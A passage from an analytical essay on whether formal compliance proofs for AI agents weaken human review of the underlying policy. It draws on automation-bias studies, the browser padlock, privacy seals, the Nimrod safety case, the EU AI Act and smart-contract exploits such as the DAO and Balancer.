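Apart from that pilot, the experiments mostly measured what happens when an aid is wrong or fails at its own job. The students' aid, for example, failed to announce the six events it was supposed to. By contrast, a sound compliance proof is correct about what it proves, but it isn't designed to find faults in the policy. A person can rightly trust it about the agent's calls but would be mistaken to extend that trust to the rules.

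This could make the problem smaller than it was in the simulator. A reviewer who understands that the proof takes the policy as given has no reason to treat the proof as evidence that the policy is sound. The engineers in earlier sections who review every specification by hand seem to think this way. Policy reviewers also don't have to meet the simulator's ten-second deadline or operate a joystick.

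On the other hand, the difference could make things worse. When an aid sometimes fails, the failures at least remind people to keep checking. In the simulator, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directions followed fewer of them. A sound proof provides no such reminder, because it is never wrong about whether the agent followed the policy. The policy's faults appear elsewhere, perhaps in the accounts. Much depends on how broadly people read the words "proved compliant", and they read certificates and seals of approval too broadly.

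### Has anyone tested it directly?

No published experiment seems to have shown people a compliance proof and then counted the errors they found in the policy. More generally, there is little research on how people respond to formal verification. *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* (2021) noted that there had been no human-centred studies of how verification affects people's use of verified software. The robo-adviser experiment by Tausch and colleagues has since measured trust and investment, but its participants had no policy to check.

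People who build verified systems have expectations, rather than data, about how well people check behind automation. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) presents a method in which an AI agent writes the code, the specification and the proof, and also restates the specification in simpler terms for a human reader. People's only duty is to review what the proof states. The simpler version is meant to make that manageable, and the design is sensible if people do the review.

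The closest study to a direct test is in *LeanSide* (2026), which presents a system that translates ordinary mathematical proofs into Lean and checks them. Students rated their confidence in each proof from 1 to 5. When a proof they had doubted passed the system's check, their confidence rose only after they had gone through the steps and seen that the formal version of each one matched what they meant. One student who had given a proof a 2 was surprised to see it pass, and became more confident only after checking the steps and reading a warning about details missing from one of them.

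This supports the freed-attention hypothesis, since the students went on to check the translation after seeing "verified". But the study measured confidence, not errors found. The students were also working on mathematics, with a system that showed them each step next to its translation, whereas a manager who sees a green tick and no formula has much less information to work with.

### How much review time should a proof save?

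A shop's reviewers haven't necessarily become careless if they spend less time after the proof arrives. Suppose they expect to find 15 problems, 10 in the agent's behaviour and 5 in the policy, and that one hour per expected problem is a sensible amount of effort. Without a proof they spend 15 hours. The proof rules out the 10 behaviour problems, so well-calibrated reviewers spend only the 5 hours on the policy. Total review time falls by two thirds, and the policy gets as much scrutiny as before.

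Now take a reviewer who also cuts the total to 5 hours but divides the time as before, two thirds on behaviour and one third on the policy:

hours on the policy = 5 × 5/15 ≈ 1.7

This could easily happen if the shop's review form still has two pages about the agent's calls and one about the rules. Both reviewers would enter 5 hours on their timesheets.

To turn hours into errors found, suppose that each hour on the policy uncovers a fifth of the errors still in it. After *h* hours, a reviewer has found 5 × (1 − 0.8^h) of the five errors. The one-fifth rate is invented, but any rate that gives diminishing returns produces the same ranking:

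| Reviewer | Hours on behaviour | Hours on policy | Policy errors found, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 10 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Proof, calibrated | 0 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Proof, shorter review with the old split | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Proof, all saved time moved to the policy | 0 | 15 | 4.8 |

The third reviewer fits the replacement hypothesis, the last fits the strongest form of the freed-attention hypothesis, and the calibrated reviewer fits neither. A reviewer who spends all 15 hours on the policy finds the most errors, but finds only 1.4 of them in the last 10 hours, and the shop may have better uses for that time. But if the reviewers were short of time before the proof arrived, they should move at least some of the saved hours to the policy.

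In practice the right number of hours won't be exactly 5. A proof removes all ten behaviour problems only if its assumptions hold, so a careful reviewer would set aside an hour or two to check them, for instance by confirming that the order database records the date of purchase. A lower number can also be justified. Whoever turned the written policy into logic had to read it closely and may have fixed two of its five errors, in which case three hours would be enough.

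The test proposed earlier, with planted faults, avoids these complications because everyone reviews the same policy. If reviewers with the proof stop early and still find as many faults as those without it, the proof has saved the shop ten hours without weakening its scrutiny of the policy.

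## When a narrow certificate is read as a broad one

Reviewers can spend their saved hours checking the policy only if they realise the proof doesn't cover it. Good evidence shows how people misread an older certificate with similar limits, the padlock next to a web address.

### The browser padlock

When a web address begins with "https", the browser encrypts everything sent between it and the site, so nobody in between can read or alter a customer's card number. Browsers have marked these connections with a padlock since the 1990s. The padlock correctly shows that the connection is encrypted, but it doesn't show whether the person running the site is honest. If a thief sets up a fake bank site with an encrypted connection, the browser will correctly display the padlock, and the thief will still receive any password a customer enters.

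In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), the Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the padlock meant. Participants could tick several answers. Only 11% ticked a secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% ticked it along with other meanings, such as that the website itself was secure, and 30% ticked only other meanings. In *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, Carroll reports that 5% of UK adults understood it.

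The 11% is a strict score, because anyone who ticked a second box failed. 70% knew that the padlock had something to do with the connection, but most of them thought it covered more than it does. A manager who reads "proved compliant" is likely to make the same mistake.

The misunderstanding was associated with greater trust. Earlier in the survey, participants had judged an unfamiliar web shop from a picture. Among those who mentioned the padlock in explaining their judgement, 88% of the people who misunderstood it agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. But this comparison leaves out over half of the people who saw the padlock, because they never mentioned it, and no participants were spending real money.

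Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite two older experiments that looked at what people did. In one, more people clicked on links in fraudulent emails or typed passwords into fake sites when the browser showed signs of encryption. In the other, a test of online banking, every participant entered a password even after the experimenters removed the padlock. So the padlock can make people less careful, but many people weren't checking for it.

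The padlock also became less informative as encryption spread. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that only 14% of the top million websites supported encrypted connections in 2013. By 2023, over 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used them, and so did nearly all phishing sites, the fake sites that collect passwords. Google had already redesigned the padlock in 2016 because people misunderstood it. In May 2023 it announced that Chrome 117, due that September, would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon but still warn people about unencrypted connections.

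The survey gives a reason to doubt that a more precise explanation would solve the problem. Participants also saw the panel that opens when someone clicks on the padlock. It states that the *connection* is secure, and seeing it made them more willing to buy from the shop. The effect was largest among people who had seen a version without any icon and had noticed that the padlock was missing. Among them, the share who would probably continue with their order rose by 62 percentage points to 78%. The researchers welcome this reassurance because the shop was legitimate. But the panel described the connection, the site's certificate and its cookies, none of which shows whether a shop delivers its goods. An accurate caption under a compliance proof could similarly reassure a manager about the refund policy, even if the caption never mentioned that policy.

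### Privacy seals and who wants one

The padlock didn't help people tell honest sites from dishonest ones, because both could easily get it. Some privacy seals were worse, because dishonest sites were more likely than honest ones to have them.

TRUSTe was the best-known company that sold such seals. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year to display its seal on their registration or checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal with about half a million others. It judged trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each web form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

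| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Sites without one | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Edelman attributes the difference to which sites apply. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that makes its money from junk mail gains much more. A strict certifier would reject the junk mail site, but TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' own statements and earned a fee for each site it accepted. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

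A seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal (874 of 516,183), compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site slightly less for having it.

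Some of the untrustworthy sites may not have broken TRUSTe's rules. One, Maxmoolah, offered free gifts to people who signed up, and a test address registered there received 485 emails a week. But its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with other companies, and TRUSTe did not limit how many emails a sign-up could lead to. Like the shop's refund agent, a site could fully comply with a bad policy.

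TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said its process was rigorous, 12% of applicants failed, and every site had to change something before getting the seal. Edelman also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. However, the difference remained statistically significant when he controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at complex sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

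A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, evaluated applicants in detail and required a good record of handling complaints. SiteAdvisor rated only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small to conclude that these sites were safer than average. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

A supplier who writes the rules can choose easy ones, even though a proof checker isn't lax the way TRUSTe was. A refund policy is easier to satisfy if it has no limit per customer, and a policy with no rules is the easiest to satisfy. If buyers look for the words "proved compliant" and don't read the policy, the suppliers with the least demanding policies have the most to gain from advertising a proof. This is a prediction from Edelman's argument, as nobody has compared the policies of suppliers who offer proofs with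 those of suppliers who don't. His data also can't show whether visitors to the certified sites were any less careful.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto hot pipes. He published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

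The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out a system's dangers and argues that they are adequately controlled. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the accident review's finding that this took nearly four years, cost over £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Risktec's summary of the review in *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the task became a "tick box" exercise. The design flaws behind the accident dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989, and earlier incidents should have served as warnings.

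The review mostly describes how people's existing confidence in the aircraft led to poor paperwork, although the case is often told as one in which paperwork made people complacent. The finished document may then have made others less careful, but a review of one accident can't establish that. There was no similar fleet without a safety case for comparison, and in his speech to the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK conference, Haddon-Cave also lists reorganisation and funding cuts at the ministry among the steps that led to the loss.

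The Nimrod safety case is also less like a compliance proof than the padlock is, because the padlock accurately indicated the connection's status, whereas the safety case's conclusion that the aircraft was safe was false. At the shop, the safety case most closely resembles the review of the refund policy. If the agent has run for a year without trouble, the people who have to validate its policy may assume the policy is fine and fill in the form accordingly.

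The Nimrod's safety case looked well scrutinised if judged by time, money or the presence of an independent adviser, yet it missed the dangers it was supposed to find. It also didn't protect the people behind it from blame, since *The Nimrod Review* held BAE Systems substantially responsible for its failure.

### Labels on AI systems

Researchers have also tested certificates for AI systems directly. The results are less alarming than the history of the padlock, but the studies mostly measured self-reported trust.

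Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. People wanted verification most, even though they understood verification seals less than the other seals they saw. Suppliers can therefore expect demand for proofs from customers who don't know what a proof covers.

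The robo-adviser experiment also found that a formal proof had almost no effect on trust. But its participants had the unusual advantage of being told, in the text about the proof, that it did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. Tausch and colleagues then told them how their imaginary investment had done after five years. On a seven-point scale, people rated their adviser's dependability at 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, even though they had read that the market was partly responsible. This difference was far larger than any between advisers with and without a proof. If managers think the same way, the shop's manager will lose faith in the refund agent whether or not it has a proof, but only after the money for the forty refunds has gone.

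Other labels did raise trust. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with labels for low, medium or high data security and privacy. Trust rose with each level. Products without a label got about as much trust as those with a medium one, so people who knew nothing about a product's privacy apparently assumed it was average. A manager who knows nothing about a policy might also assume it is average.

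People don't always read a label too broadly. In interviews for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about how well the AI performed were harder to address. The interviewees seem to have noticed the limits of what the labels covered.

One experiment came closer to measuring behaviour. According to a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and reported slightly less vigilance (3.67 against 3.87). Both differences faded once people had used the system and seen how reliable it was. The certificate also led people with an unreliable system to follow its *correct* advice more often, which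 is a benefit but doesn't mean they caught more of the wrong advice.

The fading is only partly good news for the shop. People learned how reliable this AI was by using it, but using the refund agent doesn't reveal a missing limit in the same way.

Vigilance ratings from before anyone has used a system reflect attitudes, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with an AI that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their trust in the AI but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) found a different gap. People who had used a tool that flags risks in a chatbot's answers recalled checking those answers more, but their survey responses from before and after using it showed no general increase.

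A manager's stated trust in an agent does not show how carefully the manager checks its policy. After seeing a compliance proof, a manager may report the same level of trust but read the policy less carefully, or trust the agent more and still check its rules. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that few studies have directly examined whether consumers verify advice from a company's AI in real settings.

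### When a certificate leads to more checking

Some certificates lead to scrutiny before they are issued. If TRUSTe's account is right, every site that got its seal had to fix something first. Translating the shop's written policy into logic can also lead to scrutiny, because the engineer has to decide what "up to $500 each" means.

A certificate can also attract critics, as the claims about libcrux drew criticism from a rival firm, but most shops can't count on a competitor to study their refund policy.

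In a live test that began in 2021, Google replaced the reassuring padlock with a neutral icon for some people, and they opened the panel behind it more often, according to the Chromium Blog. In the survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, however, 50% clicked on the padlock to learn more about the shop, compared with 40% who clicked on the neutral icon. The live test is better evidence of real behaviour, but the panel also contains cookie and other settings, so some of the extra clicks probably had nothing to do with trust.

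The most promising finding is that people can check an AI's errors better when they are told where it tends to fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research in three domains that supports this. The panel behind the padlock, by contrast, described only what was secure, and it made people more willing to buy. This suggests that telling the shop's manager "nothing in these rules limits how many refunds one customer can get" would help more than saying "every refund was under $500". Nobody has yet tested the two sentences against each other.

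## Organising review so that the policy is still questioned

Seven measures could keep the shop's reviewers questioning its refund policy, and the easiest is a more specific caption. Nobody has tested any of them on people reviewing a policy alongside a compliance proof. Researchers have tried several on people who check other kinds of automation, and the rest are only proposals.

| Measure | Tested on similar tasks? | Main cost |
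|---|---|---|
| Print on each proof what it does not cover | Only general warnings, with mixed results | Very little, but people may stop reading it |
| Make reviewers answerable for the outcome | Yes, with mixed results | Reviewers may object to everything to protect themselves |
| Have reviewers judge the policy before they see the proof | Yes, with some promising results | A second sitting |
| Let reviewers experience failures in training | Yes, and people relied less on the aid | An afternoon per reviewer |
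| Plant known errors | Yes, mainly as a way to measure performance | Writing realistic errors and removing them all |
| Give the policy and the proof different owners | No, only proposed | Another person's time |
| Give policies expiry dates | No, only proposed | Regular reviews, and a plan for policies that lapse |

### Warnings and responsibility

A bare reminder does little. In Skitka's simulator, the word "Verify" next to every direction reduced neither kind of error. A fuller warning worked better in *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023), where 93 people, most of them psychology students, picked five of ten applicants for each of two jobs using a dashboard that scored them all. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one whose degree it had failed to recognise. People could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

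One group read only how to use the dashboard. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. The warned group checked more, and people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. The warned group had also read more about how the dashboard worked, so the warning may not be the only reason they checked more.

A warning on a compliance proof would have to be about the policy. A program could draft one by listing every field in the shop's database that no rule uses. For the original refund rule, the list would include the customer's identity and whether the goods came back, which are good hints about what the rule is missing. But a large database might have hundreds of unused fields, so somebody would have to pick the few that matter.

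Kupfer and colleagues also told a third group that they were legally responsible for the selection and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. These people felt more responsible than the first group (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't check more. With only about 31 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers hoped to detect effects of 0.4 standard deviations, but reliably detecting a difference that size between two groups takes about 98 people in each.

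Other studies disagree about whether making people responsible improves their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator experiment in which people checked more and made better decisions when the experimenters made them responsible for their accuracy or overall performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on trained pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but perhaps only because careful pilots tend to feel that way. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, people who had to justify some of their judgements became less confident in those judgements but no more accurate.

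The shop also has to decide what its reviewers are responsible for. If they are responsible for every loss, they can protect themselves by objecting to every policy, and they may be blamed for a risk that the manager knowingly accepted. It seems fairer to hold them responsible for how they reviewed the policy, including which bad outcomes they looked for and what they reported.

### Judging the policy first

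Another option is to give reviewers only the policy at first, and show them the proof after they hand in a written list of the policy's faults. This is a cognitive forcing design, which makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. According to *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, such designs reportedly reduce over-reliance, while explanations of a model's answer can give a false impression of rigour and make people less vigilant.

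People who make their own judgement first can still be swayed by bad advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6% of cases. This should be less of a problem with a compliance proof, because the proof doesn't contradict anything the reviewer has written about the policy.

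The measure is also easy to arrange, since the policy normally exists before the proof. However, reviewers who know that a proof is coming may relax anyway. They also need to look again once the formal rules exist, because only then can they see whether the engineer interpreted "$500 each" as per order or per customer.

### Failures in training

Kupfer and colleagues summarise several experiments with process-control tasks in which people who saw an automated aid fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Showing people such failures may work better than only explaining automation errors, as Skitka did, although the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

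The shop can't stage quite the same lesson, because a sound proof isn't wrong about whether the agent followed the policy. It could instead give trainees the refund policy with a valid proof, let them approve it, and then show them the accounts after the forty refunds. The training should also include other kinds of fault, such as the lookup tool that returned the wrong date, because trainees may otherwise learn to look only for missing totals.

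### Planted errors

Airport screeners have a harder version of the reviewer's problem, because almost no bag contains a weapon and people often miss things that are rarely there. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports very poor detection of the rarest items across millions of rounds of a phone game about baggage screening. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes how people become less willing to report a target and stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Faults in policies are more common than weapons in bags, but a reviewer who has just approved twenty good policies may search the next one less thoroughly.

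Many airports therefore project stored images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. This makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback and measures how many threats they catch. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

The planted images have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them from an airport where screeners caught 88% of planted threats. By their ratings, about a third of the images were unrealistic, either because the weapon didn't fit the picture or because no terrorist would have put it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with bags. Screeners who learn to recognise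 the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. The study didn't measure whether planting threats helps screeners catch real ones.

The shop could plant faults in a copy of its policy, as in mutation testing. Deleted rules and loosened limits are the easiest faults to use, because any trace that satisfied the stricter policy also satisfies the looser one. The proof therefore remains valid, and the shop doesn't have to lie to the reviewers about it.

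Planted faults also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain:

real faults in total ≈ real faults found × (faults planted ÷ planted faults found)

If reviewers find 6 of 10 planted faults and 3 real ones, the policy probably had about 3 × 10/6 = 5 real faults, and two remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. They are probably harder, because someone at the shop thought of every planted fault, so two is probably an underestimate. The shop must also ensure that no planted fault reaches the live agent, for example by comparing the released policy with the clean original.

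### Separate owners and expiry dates

The case for a separate policy owner is that "proved compliant" describes the engineer's work. If the engineer also owns the policy, completing the proof can make the whole job seem finished, even if nobody has examined the policy. A separate owner would have to sign a statement about the policy itself, such as "I have looked for ways to lose $5,000 under these rules."

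Adding a person isn't enough. It didn't help in Skitka's simulator, perhaps partly because she told both members that they were responsible for watching the instruments and also gave the co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to do. Separate owners would have different duties, but there might then be no one responsible for translating the policy into the formula. The policy owner should probably approve a plain-English version of the formula, since the engineer can't know what the shop meant.

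An expiry date prompts people to review a policy even when it has caused no visible trouble, but its value depends on what happens if nobody does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, gives the European Commission certain powers for five-year periods that renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must at least write a report before each period ends, so somebody has to look at how it used those powers.

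A refund policy that renewed automatically could go unread for years. The shop could instead set an expiry date, after which the agent passes all refunds over $100 to staff until the policy is renewed. That takes staff time, and a busy manager may renew the policy on the last day without reading it. Requiring a new list of possible abuses with each renewal would make it a little harder to skip the reading. The shop should also bring the expiry date forward if it gives the agent a new tool or if refunds rise sharply.

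### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

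The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but the amending regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation lists late technical standards among the reasons for the delay. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a looser duty is already in force, which requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

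Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough to remedy it. They worry that providers will merely tell overseers that the bias exists. The company that uses the system controls many of the causes, such as a heavy workload, but Article 14 places the duty on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the company should share this duty, because Article 26 already requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

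Enforcement would be difficult too. One bad decision rarely shows that the overseer was biased, and recreating the conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at how quickly the overseer approved each case. They also recognise that people who hear too much about automation bias may start rejecting good advice.

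The experiments support part of this criticism. Awareness helped the people Kupfer and colleagues warned, but in Skitka's study it didn't reduce the more worrying omission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves read Article 14 as requiring measures that work, because it demands effective oversight.

The wording of Article 14 also leaves a gap, because it is about relying on a system's *output*, and a proof about the system is arguably not part of its output. A provider could warn overseers about the agent's answers but give them a proof without any warning.

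Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight scheme for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers will require such expensive tests. Companies can run them even if the law doesn't require it.

### A test with planted faults

In the test proposed earlier, the organiser randomly assigns reviewers to two groups. One group gets a proof that every call complied with the policy, and the other must check the calls itself. Each reviewer works alone on a policy with one planted fault and decides when to stop. Somebody who doesn't know which reviewers had the proof then scores their reports. The faults should come from real mistakes where possible, so that they don't look out of place in the policy.

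Suppose reviewers without the proof find the fault 60% of the time, and the company wants to know whether the proof lowers this to 45%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of reviews needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

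Here p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.45 and p̄ is their average, 0.525. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The expression in square brackets is about 1.97, so n ≈ 3.89 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 173.

That means 346 reviewers in total, far more than most companies have. With only 20 in each group, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 15%, so a small company that found no fall would have very little evidence that none had occurred.

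Planting several faults in each policy reduces the number of reviewers, but by less than one might hope, because a careful reviewer tends to find many faults and a careless one few. If *m* is the number of faults per reviewer and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's results are across faults, each group needs roughly:

reviewers = 173 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ÷ m

If ρ is 0.2, which is only a guess, giving each reviewer five faults would reduce the number of reviewers needed to 63 per group, and ten faults would reduce it to 49. However many faults each reviewer was given, the number would not fall below 35. Several companies could pool their reviewers, or a supplier could run the test with its customers. If the reviewers are language models, hundreds of runs are cheap, but repeating one model on one policy doesn't produce independent reviews, so the test would need many different policies.

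If the group with the proof finds 45% of the faults and the other group 60%, the proof has probably weakened scrutiny, as the replacement hypothesis predicts. With 173 reviews per group, the fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25 percentage points. If the time records show that reviewers with the proof stopped early, the company could have them judge the policy before seeing the proof. If they worked as long as the other group, they may have spent the time studying the proof, and the company could give them a list of abuses to search for instead.

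Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. If both groups found 60%, the results would still be compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 10 points. Showing with the same power that the proof lowers the share found by less than 5 points would take nearly 1,200 reviews per group. If the proof halved the review time, many companies would accept the remaining uncertainty.

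An improvement would support the freed-attention hypothesis, provided that reviewers with the proof hadn't just objected to more rules, sound or faulty. The organiser should therefore count objections to sound rules as well as faults found. Even a real improvement might not last, because people who know they are in an experiment may use the time they save more conscientiously than they normally would. The company could check this by planting a few faults in routine reviews six months later.

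A third group could receive the proof with a caption that points out the missing limit per customer. For a fair test, the planted faults should include some that the caption doesn't mention. If reviewers found the missing limit more often but the other faults less often, the caption would have drawn their attention to that gap and away from the others.

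## Investigating harm when the code ran as written

Even careful reviewers miss faults, so a company also needs a way to work out what caused a loss. If the refund agent's trace satisfies its rules, the investigator can rule out a rule violation by the agent and look for the fault elsewhere. Smart contracts are good cases to practice on because anyone can read the code and the record of what it did.

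### Working backwards from the loss

The investigator needs the written policy and formal rules that applied on the day, the full trace including blocked calls, and records from outside the system, such as the courier's. Five questions then lead back from what the agent did to what people wanted:

1. Enforcement: did every action go through the check, and does the trace still pass when the investigator reruns the rules on it? If not, the agent may have broken a rule after all.
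2. Surroundings: were the facts behind each check true? The shop's lookup tool, for example, may have returned the wrong date.
3. Formal rules: does the written policy forbid something that the formal rules allowed? Someone who knows the policy but has never seen the formula can best answer this.
4. Written policy: does it allow something that its owner would have refused if anyone had asked beforehand?
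5. Intent: did the owner know about the risk and accept it, or want two things that conflict, such as instant refunds and no fraud?

Investigators can answer much of the first question with software, but the last two depend on what people remember and admit. After the forty refunds, almost any manager would say they never meant to allow them. An email from before the fraud in which the manager rejected a similar claim would be much better evidence than that statement.

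Several links can fail at once, so the investigator should ask all five questions even after finding a fault. For each faulty link, it helps to ask whether the loss would still have happened if that link had been sound and the others unchanged.

Investigators can separately examine whether the proof made people less careful. Good evidence would be meeting minutes that list the proof as a reason for a shorter review, a question removed from the review form, or a warning that somebody closed because the code had passed an audit.

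### The DAO: the same share, paid again and again

The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. In spring 2016, investors put in about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million, and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. Anyone who disagreed with the majority could split off and take their share to a new fund, known as a child DAO. The code handled a split in this order:

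1. Work out the investor's share from their token balance.
2. Send that much ether to the child DAO.
3. Pay the investor any reward due to them.
4. Set the investor's token balance to zero.

An investor could be a smart contract, and on Ethereum a payment to a contract can start that contract's code. The attacker's contract responded to the payment in step 3, however small, by requesting another split. The token balance was not yet zero, so the split code sent the same share again, which led to another payment and another request. An investor with a share of 100 ether could move 500 ether with five requests. Setting the balance to zero before making any payments would have prevented this.

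On 17 June 2016, an attacker used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, worth $50 million to $60 million, into a child DAO.

The DAO's website described what the fund's code was supposed to do, but its terms said the description was only educational and the code would prevail if the two differed. The DAO had no separate specification, so the code was its own specification. Any program satisfies a specification that consists of the program itself, so a proof of compliance would have been trivial.

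The next day, someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter, but nobody confirmed who wrote it. The writer cited the terms, claimed to have rightfully earned the ether through a feature of the code, and threatened to sue anyone who took it back. No court ruled on this claim, though defendants later made related arguments in cases involving the exchange Mango Markets and a group of Ethereum trading bots.

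If an investigator takes the terms literally, no link failed. But the description is good evidence of what people wanted, whatever its legal force. It said that people who split off would take their share, and nobody who read it could have expected them to take the same share repeatedly. On that reading, the description was sound and the code implemented it incorrectly.

Most people involved in the response didn't treat the code as final either. The child DAO's rules locked up the stolen ether for several weeks, which left time for a vote. Voters with about 87% of the ether in the vote supported reversing the loss, but all the voters together held less than 6% of all ether. On 20 July, most of the network switched to new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. This change is called a fork because a minority rejected it and kept the old record, now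 known as Ethereum Classic.

Public warnings preceded the attack. On 27 May, Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer called for a moratorium on The DAO, mainly because of flaws in its voting rules. On 9 June, the developer Peter Vessenes described the repeated-withdrawal flaw as a general danger in Ethereum contracts. Three days later, Stephan Tual of Slock.it, the company behind The DAO's code, acknowledged the flaw in the function that paid out rewards but said no funds were at risk because there were no rewards to pay yet. The attacker reached the main fund through the split function, which called the reward function before clearing the balance.

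An investigation can examine whether trust in the code reduced scrutiny. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2017 report on The DAO, Slock.it's founders had told the public about a five-day review by a leading security firm. That may have reassured investors, but outsiders clearly kept examining the code. Slock.it's own response to the warning was too narrow, and records of that week's work could show why. If the developers decided not to search for the same pattern elsewhere because the code had passed its review, that would be evidence that they relied on the review instead of further scrutiny.

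### Balancer: a proof about something else

Unlike The DAO, Balancer had formally verified properties. It is an exchange where people trade against pools of tokens, and suppliers of the tokens receive shares in the pool. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained pools across several blockchains. The usual loss estimate of $128 million comes from the security firm PeckShield. Rekt's *Balancer* could trace about $111 million of it and counted $38.4 million recovered or frozen.

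The flaw was in how the code rounded numbers. Some tokens are worth slightly more than the token they trade against, so the code multiplied amounts by an exchange rate before working out a price, then dropped any fraction. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give an example from the attack in which someone takes out 17 of a token's smallest units:

17 × 1.0581 ≈ 17.99, which the code rounded down to 17

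The pool therefore charged about 5.5% too little. The error would be negligible in a normal trade, where the amount is about a billion billion times larger.

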